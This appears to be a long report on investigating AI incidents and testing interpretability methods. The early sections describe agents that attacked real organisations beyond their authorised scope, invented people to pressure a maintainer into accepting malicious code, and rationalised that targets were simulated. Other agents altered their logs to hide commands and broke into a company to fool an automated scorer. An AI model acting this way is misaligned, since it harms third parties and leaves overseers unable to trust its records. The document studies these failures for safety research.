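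When Mythos 5 saw signs that the target was real, the share of re-runs in which it noted this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but its actions hardly changed. If it had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was real had that effect, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of re-runs. Mythos 5 seems to have used any remaining doubt about whether the target was real as an excuse to continue.

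Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part, so evidence that the model lacked permission made a difference but proof that the company existed did not. Someone who read only the list of incidents would probably have given both models the same diagnosis, but a clearer notice on the target's systems would have been a reasonable remedy for only one of them.

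Anthropic suspected that momentum was also a cause, and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in bounds. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of re-runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read. When one, two or three of the model's own turns followed the reminder, the figure fell to 55%, 45% and 40%. Without a reminder, it never stopped. An instruction at the start of a run lasting many hours may therefore be much less effective than a test over a few steps would suggest.

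The re-runs also overturned an encouraging finding. In July, Anthropic had noted that the internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped its attack on its own after recognising a real company. When researchers re-ran the model from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of cases. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in each later set of ten actions, it would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If the same cause kept making it continue, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth, but the single good outcome was weak evidence about the model.

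Another edit pointed to a possible remedy. The researchers told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had broken. It gave up in every re-run that started when its target disappeared. It gave up within ten turns in 40% of the re-runs that started later, while it was reasoning about whether the internet was real.

These experiments have a weakness that the coding example did not. Each re-run begins with the model's earlier actions still in the record, including harmful ones, so the model may partly be continuing a pattern. The researchers also used AI graders to classify thousands of outputs. They trust comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually affect both conditions.

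### Why the activations counted for little

Investigators can check a model's account of itself against its activations. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which put activations into words, and a simpler tool, the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word in ordinary text.

While Mythos 5 was describing its surroundings as simulated, the template lens showed words of doubt such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The model also explicitly called the environment simulated for 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that something was real, although the nearby text did not.

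Both results are consistent with unspoken doubt, but Anthropic calls them inconclusive on their own. Autoencoders produce made-up details, and a score for a single word is hard to interpret. Even an accurate description can be ambiguous. A mention of a "real" payment page may reflect doubt about the simulation, or only that the page loaded properly. It would help to know how often such descriptions appear when the environment really is simulated.

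The same difficulty affected a search for signs of rationalisation in the models' answers to follow-up questions. The researchers found a stable signal in 103 (about 4%) of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had described its actions as harmless. Some of the tool's descriptions mentioned "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation, so the tool may only have been summarising the text.

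For the research model, the signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which the model promised not to attack real targets and then carried on. It did not appear reliably when the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. This is the right comparison, but it means little unless there were many answers in which the model stopped. If there were only 15, a signal that occurs in 10 of 210 cases would be absent from all of them about half the time by chance.

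Anthropic trusts the written reasoning and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is surprising, since trusting the written reasoning led to the wrong conclusion in July. Re-runs deserve more weight because they measure what the model does when the evidence changes. The diagnosis would be considerably weaker without them, but much the same without the activations.

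### The search for a cause in training

The experiments identified what the models responded to, but not how Mythos 5 came to reason this way. Anthropic searched the model's training for an explanation and found no single root cause.

If reinforcement learning had rewarded biased reasoning, such reasoning should have become more common during training. Milder forms, such as deciding to break a rule because the grader would not check it, appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training attempts early on but only 2.0% near the end.

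The researchers also looked for reckless or dishonest acts that a model had excused on the grounds that a website was simulated. In one group of computer tasks, where the websites really were simulated, the rate for Mythos 5 fell from 0.65% to 0.14%. Anthropic suggests that training largely on simulations may lead models to treat unclear situations as simulated. This could explain a general tendency, but not why Mythos 5 was so much worse than other models. The newer Claude Opus 5 had a slightly higher rate late in its training, 0.21%, but behaved better in most of the later tests.

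Changing the training gives better evidence. Anthropic had built some deliberately impossible tasks, in which a model earned a reward only by accepting that it could not finish. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early examples of these tasks and one without. Anthropic released the version trained without them because staff found it more usable and its safety results were only slightly worse.

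After the incidents, the researchers took a copy of the model from midway through its training and trained it further on a broader set of such tasks. They scored biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The copy averaged about 5.2 before this further training and about 2.8 after it, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake, and thinks the omission probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

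This is the sort of retraining experiment that was missing from the case of the replies in Russian. It still doesn't settle the question, because the researchers tested a broader set of tasks than the one they had left out, and measured biased reasoning rather than attacks. Other results suggest that the difference between biased reasoning and attacks matters. Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 all had worse average scores for biased reasoning than Mythos 5, yet in a simulated exercise modelled on the incidents, they took severely harmful actions in 21–39% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Biased reasoning, at least as this test measures it, can't be the only thing that set Mythos 5 apart.

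Anthropic calls the misconfiguration the proximate, or most immediate, cause and believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The instructions also failed to specify which systems were in bounds. Correcting these errors would prevent a repeat in the same test environment, but it would not prevent similar behavior by a model that someone deliberately connects to the internet.

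### The same model with deliberate internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. One model, Mythos 5, took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it.

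Anthropic notes in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, as was then its standard practice. This kind of behaviour therefore does not require an accidental connection, which counts against the July explanation. The test design still mattered, and the institute acknowledged that its own choices had enabled the incident "to some degree", according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

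*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the institute's inquiry. When an agent's record grows too long, the agent continues from a summary of it. The team took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation. They also asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

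After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it still attacked in every re-run, even with all 16 additions. The team then added a section to the summary that explicitly instructed the model not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 re-runs. Two organisations using similar methods on different incidents had found the same gap between the model's answers and its actions.

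The institute's researchers also examined the model's arguments and listed 15 types that they considered clearly invalid. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, and Mythos 5 often inferred from this that the maintainer must be an AI. A human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file, so it does not help to distinguish the two. Every invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas some random mistakes would have favoured the opposite conclusion.

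Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5's safety training carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They left this open, since testing it would require detailed knowledge of how Anthropic trained the model.

The two organisations disagree about why newer models behave better, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) also reports. Anthropic mainly credits changes in training. The institute's team thinks Claude Opus 5.5, which never attacked in their re-runs, may behave better partly because it notices that it might be being tested. The team excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from these experiments because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to mean much.

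Both explanations could be true, and Anthropic's retraining experiment does not distinguish between them, because it also took place in simulations. Practice on impossible tasks might teach a model to stop when it should, or to recognise the sort of task researchers set as a test. Investigators could try removing the suspicion of being tested from a newer model's reasoning and rerunning the model. If it then attacked more often, that would suggest the improvement depended partly on the model suspecting a test.

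### An investigation without the model

Investigators of the summer's largest incident had far more text to work with but fewer ways to test it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their evidence in detail.

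The investigators had about 1,300 records of individual agents' runs, including the unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 had joined the attack. To check how complete the records were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action in the records that had produced each one. They estimated that the records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

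The investigators could not query the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not ask it follow-up questions, re-run it with edited evidence or examine its activations.

Investigators had no working copy of the model, which limited what they could conclude about causes. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and their reasoning and messages indicate that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automatic scorer. They believed the scorer would read their records to check how they had obtained an answer, although OpenAI had not set up any such check. With a working copy, investigators could have corrected that belief, or offered the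 agents a way to give up, and counted how many still joined the attack. Instead, they had to infer the motive from what the agents wrote, as Anthropic had in July.

The records were not entirely trustworthy, because agents had experimented with making a record show one command while they ran another. About 7% of the records contained such substitutions. The substitutions METR found were small, obvious tests, but a successful deception would be harder to find. Investigators need logs that the agents cannot alter, preferably from the surrounding network as well as from the agents' own runs.

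No one could read that much text in six days, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. These agents made mistakes, in one case overlooking a large amount of data, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also been based on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but isn't confident that it would have noticed them. Anthropic's automated search was also fallible, missing the incident involving Opus 4.6, which staff found in August while gathering records to share with METR.

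OpenAI had good reason to lock away a model that had just taken part in a large attack. But investigators can run a dangerous model without giving it access to anything real by simulating the outside world, as both Anthropic and the institute did. Keeping an isolated copy for this purpose seems worthwhile, because investigators cannot tell from records alone what the model would have done if one thing had been different. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR has urged companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones.

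The scope METR had agreed with OpenAI did not include how training had produced the agents' behaviour, and its investigators offered no answer. That is frustrating for anyone who wants to prevent the next incident, but it makes clear that the question is still open. Anthropic's July account gave a plausible cause and a straightforward repair, and a company in a hurry could have closed the connection and stopped there without examining Mythos 5.

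## When an explanation is not true to the model

An explanation is plausible if it fits what its readers know and expect, and faithful to the degree that it matches the model's actual computation. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful. Anthropic's July account of its hacking incidents was easy to believe, and it took experiments to show that part of it was wrong. Or suppose a heatmap for one of the bearing networks highlighted the vibrations that a worn bearing produces, while the network was actually recognising individual bearings. A mechanic would approve of the heatmap, but the network would still fail on a bearing it hadn't seen before.

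An unfaithful explanation can also cause a false alarm, for example by highlighting a hospital tag that a sound model ignores. The team would then spend time repairing a working model, and might make it worse. False reassurance is usually more harmful, because the faulty model stays in use. Expert review alone doesn't prevent either mistake, because experts compare the explanation with what they know about bearings or X-rays, not with what the network computed. The invented details in natural language autoencoders' descriptions are a recent example of unfaithfulness, but researchers found the problem much earlier in heatmaps.

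### Replacing the weights with random numbers

An edge detector is simple software that traces the outlines in a picture. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that its output looks strikingly like the heatmaps from some attribution methods, and can seem to mark exactly what a classifier ought to be looking at. But an edge detector never uses the classifier, so it can't reveal anything about the classifier's faults. The researchers devised a test for attribution methods that might have the same defect:

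1. Compute a heatmap for a picture, using the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the heatmap again.
3. Do the same to the next layer back, and continue until the network has lost everything it learned.
4. Measure how similar each new heatmap is to the original.

If a heatmap hardly changes when the network's weights are randomised, it can't have depended on what the network learned. The team also randomised single layers and left the others intact. In another test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise its training pictures, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

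The simplest attribution method, the gradient, measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Its heatmaps changed a lot when the researchers randomised the weights, so it passed the test. Guided backpropagation is a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network. This gives cleaner heatmaps, but they stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised.

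Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After several rounds of randomisation a person could still make out the bird in the heatmap, although the positive and negative shares had become scrambled. A weighted sum shows how this can happen. With a baseline of zero, each pixel's share is its weight times its brightness:

| Pixel | Brightness | Trained weight | Share | Random weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
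| Background | 0 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Object | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Object | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A black background gets a share of zero whatever the weights are. If the heatmap shows only the size of each share, the object stands out both before and after the weights change, even though both of its shares have changed sign. The shape comes from the picture, but someone judging by eye could easily attribute it to the network.

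In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) dispute how much the test proves, because many of its pictures contained a single object. An untrained network's heatmap may highlight the object because nothing else is there, and a trained network's heatmap should highlight it too, so their similarity doesn't count against the method. Yona and Greenfeld built a fairer task by joining pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and training a network to name only the one from a chosen group. With guided backpropagation, the untrained network's heatmap covered both objects and the trained network's covered only the espresso. Guided backpropagation therefore passed, but the plain gradient did too, so they suspect that the test is too easy to separate good methods from poor ones.

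Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that pure noise gets an excellent score on these checks, because two random patterns have nothing in common. This gives noisy methods such as the gradient an unfair advantage. Also, randomising only the last few layers leaves the earlier ones intact. If those earlier layers ignore part of a picture, no later layer can respond to it, so a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same.

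Binder and colleagues also ran a test in which they replaced patches of a picture with blurred copies and checked whether the patches with the largest shares affected the output most. Guided backpropagation did clearly better than the gradient, and so did layer-wise relevance propagation, the method used to discover the horse tag. Lapuschkin, who worked on that discovery, also co-wrote the Binder study.

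Nobody in this dispute defends a heatmap that would look the same for any network. If a method fails the randomisation test, the cause is worth investigating, but passing is weak evidence that its heatmaps are faithful to the network. The patch test seems more useful to an engineer choosing a method because it compares the heatmap with the effect of altering parts of the image. However, blurred patches can also produce images unlike any the network was trained on.

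### Faults that nobody suspects

An explanation method can respond to a network's weights and still fail to reveal a fault. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested this on networks with planted faults. Some networks learned to estimate a child's bone age group from hand X-rays, with a hospital tag, the letters "MGH", added to the training images of the youngest group. Other networks learned from images with stripes or a blurred background instead of the tag. The paper did the same with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

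They then confirmed that each network relied on the artefact. They took images that the network had assigned to other classes, added the artefact, and counted how often the answer switched:

spurious score = P(network chooses the artefact's class after the artefact is added | it chose another class before).

A network with a score above 0.85 counted as faulty. One that scored below 0.1 for every artefact and every class counted as sound.

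The team tested three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution, for which they used four methods, produces heatmaps. Concept activation requires the user to supply examples of a concept, such as "hospital tag", and estimates how much the network's output depends on it. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

For the heatmaps, the researchers measured similarity to an ideal picture in which only the tag lights up. On their scale, 0.5–0.7 is moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 is high. All the images in this comparison contained the tag:

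| Method | Hands, faulty network | Hands, sound network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad, an averaged gradient | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it. In the dog pictures, the gradient's heatmaps for the sound network looked more like the ideal picture of a fault than those for the faulty network did. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted in one of these heatmaps would have learned almost nothing about whether the network relied on it. Guided backpropagation, which failed the 2018 test, was the best at highlighting a real dependence on the tag but also the most prone to false alarms.

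An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it, so the researchers compared faulty and sound networks on untagged images. For the hand X-rays, guided backpropagation gave very similar heatmaps for both networks (a similarity score of 0.75). The other methods gave heatmaps that were only weakly similar (0.35–0.39). But an engineer would need a sound copy of the network to notice the difference, and no heatmap can highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

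All the heatmap methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. This is probably because a heatmap shows where the important pixels are but not which of their properties matters. If a heatmap highlights the background, the cause could be the background's sharpness, its colour or something in it.

Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but it did not reliably detect the blur. It gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When the researchers tested only ordinary medical concepts, they could not distinguish the faulty network's results from the sound one's. Training-point ranking also worked only if someone knew to start from an image containing the artefact.

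The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Among people not warned about possible artefacts, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds. The median for a sound classifier stayed at 4 with heatmaps or concept scores. The explanations seem to have made people more doubtful of the faulty classifier, so "ineffective" may be slightly harsh. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and few teams would withdraw a model for that. The faulty classifier's median fell to 2 only among people who knew about the artefacts and had concept scores.

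An engineer who suspects that a model relies on a tag can add the tag to some pictures and count how often the model's answer changes, as the researchers did to calculate the spurious score. This is quicker and less ambiguous than interpreting heatmaps. Explanations would be most useful when nobody has a suspicion to test, but that is when they performed worst. Faults that engineers already suspect are also the most likely to have a test or safeguard before the model enters service.

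Lapuschkin and colleagues found a tag that nobody suspected, so the negative result doesn't always hold. Their tag was visible, out of place and common. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one, so a person who looked at ten random horse heatmaps had an 89% chance of seeing at least one tag. If only one picture in 200 had a tag, the chance would be 5%, and the person would need to look at about 460 heatmaps to raise it to 90%. Grouping heatmaps automatically, as that team also did, makes it practical to review large numbers of them, but it doesn't help with a cue that a heatmap can't represent, such as blur.

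### Findings in untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scan with the usual methods of the time. The analysis found spots in the fish's brain that seemed to respond to the photographs. A scan contains so many spots that some will seem to respond by chance unless the researchers correct for the number of comparisons.

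*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a more persistent form. The paper cites work in which heatmaps, probes, sparse autoencoders and even intervention-based methods produced believable explanations of networks with random weights. In its own demonstration, a probe used the activations of a randomised BERT language model to distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones more accurately than chance.

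Correcting for multiple comparisons isn't enough here, because the probe has found something real. Words such as "terrible" are in the input, and random layers scramble them without destroying the information. Beating a coin toss therefore does not show that the network learned anything about sentiment. The paper proposes to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against an explicit alternative, such as the same network with random weights. An engineer applies the method to the real network and to B randomised copies, and counts the copies, k, that score at least as well as the real network. The probability of so good a score if training had made no difference is at most about

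p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

If three of 100 copies match the real network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test doesn't have to take much compute.

Probes on every layer of the trained BERT recognised sentiment better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the copies. The third experiment tested whether a small model called Pythia represents where places are on a map. A probe could recover much of the geography from the numbers that represent each place name before any layer had processed them. Even so, probes on the final trained layers clearly outperformed those on randomised layers. Comparison with randomised models can therefore support a finding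 as well as undermine one. The probe's accuracy on sentiment is not evidence that BERT has learned about sentiment, though BERT may still have done so.

Several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence. The paper considers this the deeper problem, and a comparison with random networks doesn't solve it. One cause is overdetermination, where either of two components is enough to produce an output. "The network uses A" and "the network uses B" then both predict every output correctly, and neither is simpler than the other. In a case this small, restoring one component at a time would settle the question. In a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish between the explanations, so the paper recommends reporting every explanation that still fits.

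The paper accepts usefulness as a goal for explanations, even if an engineer might say it is the only one that matters, but argues that a test of usefulness also needs a comparison because random explanations may pass it too. It exempts exploratory work that aims to generate hypotheses. This covers much of what engineers do with explanations, including Anthropic's use of natural language autoencoders, as long as someone tests the hypotheses before acting on them.

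Comparing trained networks with randomised ones has also revealed a problem with how sparse autoencoders are evaluated. Researchers commonly have one language model describe each feature the autoencoder finds, then check whether a language model can use the description to predict where the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that features from randomised networks often scored about as well as features from trained ones, particularly in larger networks. The descriptions may still have been correct, because features in the randomised networks tended to respond to one or a few particular words, which is easy to describe. In trained networks, features became less tied to single words in later layers, but the usual scores did not reflect that difference.

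Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. Versions with some parts held at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and worked equally well for targeted edits to a model's behaviour. The researchers also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although their reconstructions explained 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%.

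The autoencoders recovered almost only common features. Common features account for most of the variance, so an autoencoder can get a high reconstruction score while missing nearly all the rare ones. This is a serious weakness for fault detection, because testing will usually expose faults with common triggers, and interpretability is needed more for faults with rare ones.

Sparse autoencoders trained on real networks capture more than noise. In *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for these autoencoders, they clearly outperformed autoencoders trained on a randomised network in most tests that used labelled concepts, but only slightly in automated interpretability scores. Those scores may therefore be a poor guide to an autoencoder's quality, and an engineer shouldn't rely on them to decide which features to trust.

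### Finding the step that failed

A poor description of a feature can have two sources. The autoencoder may have produced a feature with no clear meaning, or the language model may have misdescribed a good one. A single score can't distinguish them, and the repairs are different. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a system that helps experts sort features into five categories:

| Category | What the expert finds | Source of the failure |
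|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The description fits the text that activates the feature | None |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | Autoencoder |
| Noisy activation | The feature responds to unrelated pieces of text | Autoencoder |
| Missed syntax | The description omits a pattern in the form of words | Language model |
| Missed context | The description omits a topic or tone | Language model |

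The system shows descriptions of each feature from three language models, highlights where the descriptions agree, and displays examples of text that activates the feature. One feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Each description looked fine separately, and an expert noticed that the first feature missed "state" only by comparing the two.

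Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours inspecting and categorising roughly 100 of 16,384 features from Google's Gemma 2, and software extended their judgements to the rest. By this method, 45–51% of the features were well explained. Most of the others had noisy activations, so rewriting their descriptions would not have helped.

Kim and colleagues compared the experts' labels with a reference set of 233 features to see what the experts added. They used F1 scores averaged over the five categories, so that rare categories counted as much as common ones. Labelling by automated scores alone reached 0.36 and wrongly marked 58% of the noisy features as well explained. Individual experts, with the software's help, reached only 0.37–0.41, but pooling all three experts' labels raised the score to 0.62.

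Most of the improvement came from replacing the software's guesses with judgements by people who had inspected the features. The guesses scored 0.23–0.29 on the reference set, which contained many difficult cases. The estimate that about half the features are well explained depends heavily on such guesses, so it is rough. One author produced the reference labels with a language model, so they are not independent proof of what the features mean. The study gives good reason to distrust automated scores, but having experts inspect every feature would take months.

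### Calibrating methods on planted faults

Engineers can test an explanation method by planting faults in some models, leaving others sound, and measuring the rates of correct detections and false alarms. They need both rates to work out how strongly a clean review suggests that a model is sound. The 2022 study was a test of this kind, and its poor results don't mean that every method would do badly.

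Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, report better results without specifying in advance what their system should look for. For each target sound, such as applause, they trained one classifier on clips that also contained a second sound, such as laughter, and another on clips without it. Four of the five classifiers trained with a second sound came to rely on it. The one for splashing or pouring liquid had a recall of 0.85 when a woman was speaking in the clips and 0.58 when nobody was speaking. Guessing would give 0.5.

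The system silences short segments of a clip to find which ones affect the classifier's output, and keeps the most important tenth. Six audio models describe what remains. A language model then looks for descriptions that recur across 30 clips, and the system keeps those supported by at least three of the six audio models. It reported laughter, male speech and speaking for three of the four faulty classifiers. For the fourth, which relied on wind, it reported only a "continuous sound". None of the planted sounds appeared in the reports for the five classifiers trained without them.

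This encouraging result suggests that summarising many explanations works better than inspecting them one at a time. However, every training clip of the target sound also contained the planted one, which makes the pattern unusually easy to find. The reports on the clean applause classifier included "beep" and "explosion". Bolaños and colleagues attribute the explosion to audio models confusing applause with explosions, and the beep to music that cuts off abruptly. An engineer who didn't know this might have wasted time looking for beeps.

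Researchers can also use planted faults to test interventions, which this field relies on to check everything else. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes language models with added hidden pathways that stay inactive on every test prompt but become active when someone pushes the model's activations outside their normal range. An intervention can then produce the expected answer through a pathway the model never normally uses, leading an engineer to conclude wrongly that they have found the mechanism. The paper reports that checking whether the altered activations looked normal did not reliably expose the mistake. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, however, successful interventions almost never showed the clearest form of this problem. Editing an input avoids this risk because the model processes the edited input in the ordinary way.

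Calibration is most informative when it includes a comparison with simpler methods. *Pando* (2026) trains language models to follow a known decision rule based on ten named fields, such as the entries on a form. An AI agent sees ten examples of a model's decisions and predicts others. Some agents also receive an interpretability tool's output for the same ten examples, so any improvement must come from the tool.

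A good calibration result shows that a method can find faults like the planted ones, in models like those tested. A bad result is often more useful, since a method that misses a large planted tag is unlikely to find a subtle natural cue. Calibration can't establish the detection rate for natural faults, because nobody knows how closely they resemble the planted ones.

*AuditBench* (2026) found that interpretability tools helped an AI agent find behaviours that researchers had planted by training models on invented documents. The gains did not carry over to models that had learned the same kinds of behaviour from example conversations, or had received stronger training against revealing them. On these models, the same tools often made the agent do worse. Success may depend even more on whether a behaviour was planted at all. Karvonen and colleagues contrast their negative result on ordinary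 errors with the clear benefits others found on planted ones, and suggest training the tools on naturally occurring behaviour.

Suppose that 10% of models are faulty, and that a method detects 90% of planted faults and wrongly flags 20% of sound models. If it also detects 90% of real faults, a clean result lowers the probability of a fault from 10% to 1.4%. If it detects only 30% of real faults, the probability falls only to 8.9%, and the review was hardly worth doing. The calibration data would be identical in both cases because they come from planted faults.

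Engineers could narrow this gap by testing methods on real faults whose causes they already know, such as the horse tag, the letters on the X-rays and the padding around the aeroplanes. These tests would be more realistic than tests on planted faults, but they would cover only faults that people have found.

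## Whether engineers find faults with explanations in practice

Even an accurate explanation of a model improves reliability only if someone reads it, notices the fault and acts. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 articles, distinguishes measures of an explanation's own quality, such as completeness, from measures of its effect on users. The relevant effects here are whether people with explanations catch more faults than people without them, how many false alarms they raise and how long they take.

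Suppose reviewers who see only a model's predictions flag 50% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones, while reviewers who also see explanations flag 70% and 20%. If 100 of 1,000 models are faulty, the reviewers with explanations catch 20 more faulty models but raise 90 more false alarms. The extra false alarms might be acceptable for a medical device but not for a film recommender.

To test whether explanations help engineers find faults, a study needs a model with a known fault and a control group that sees only the model's predictions. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes this design. Many studies use easier measures, such as preferences or self-ratings. *HiBug2* (2025) presents a tool for finding groups of images that a classifier gets wrong, but its user study reports only that four practitioners preferred the tool to its predecessor.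 In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) had a language model write explanations of charts such as SHAP plots. Among 128 participants, the added text raised self-rated understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. Higher trust is a benefit only if the model is reliable, and a good explanation of a faulty model should lower trust.

People can also find an explanation helpful when it misleads them. In *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), 32 participants judged whether models had classified product photographs correctly. An explanation counted as misleading if the participant called it helpful and then reached the wrong verdict. This happened in 3.1% of responses for the paper's own system and in 11.7% and 18.4% for two others. Participants found one of those two slightly more helpful than the paper's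 own system.

### A visible formula and an odd apartment

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Within each experiment, everyone who had the model saw the same apartments and predictions. Some also saw the model's formula, a weighted sum of either two or eight inputs. The two-input version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

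This formula ignores how many bedrooms share the bathrooms, a fault that anyone who has looked for a home could spot. The researchers tested it with a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment, which the model priced far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. Those shown the two-input formula were also the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they had not failed to understand it.

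The effect appeared in the first experiment and again in the second, which scaled the prices down to typical American levels. It disappeared in the third, where people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. In the fourth, it returned for people who received no warning but essentially vanished for those told that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people overlooked the odd apartment because the numbers in the formula overloaded them. In the first two experiments, people had just predicted that the model would give a high price, and they may also have anchored on that prediction. The fourth experiment left out the prediction and the effect remained, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation.

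The participants were not engineers, and the study used only one kind of model. The formula was useful to the researchers themselves, who chose the odd apartments by noticing how much weight it gave to bathrooms. They were looking for a case where the model would fail, while the participants were trying to price apartments.

### Stories that fit any chart

Professionals can make similar mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Five had SHAP charts, and the other six had an additive model of the kind that Caruana, a co-author of this study, had used for pneumonia.

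The researchers included six problems that data scientists had told them were common. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made predicted income jump at 38. Only four of the 11 participants questioned the jump. One said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided it made sense. One person noticed that three job categories were the same category under different names.

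On average, the participants identified only 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers asked a question about each one and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. The participants still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Nobody attempted the task without a tool, so the study can't show whether the charts helped.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model than those who saw genuine charts, but they found the explanations about as reasonable and were about as willing to deploy the model. About two-thirds of all respondents rated the model as more ready than not.

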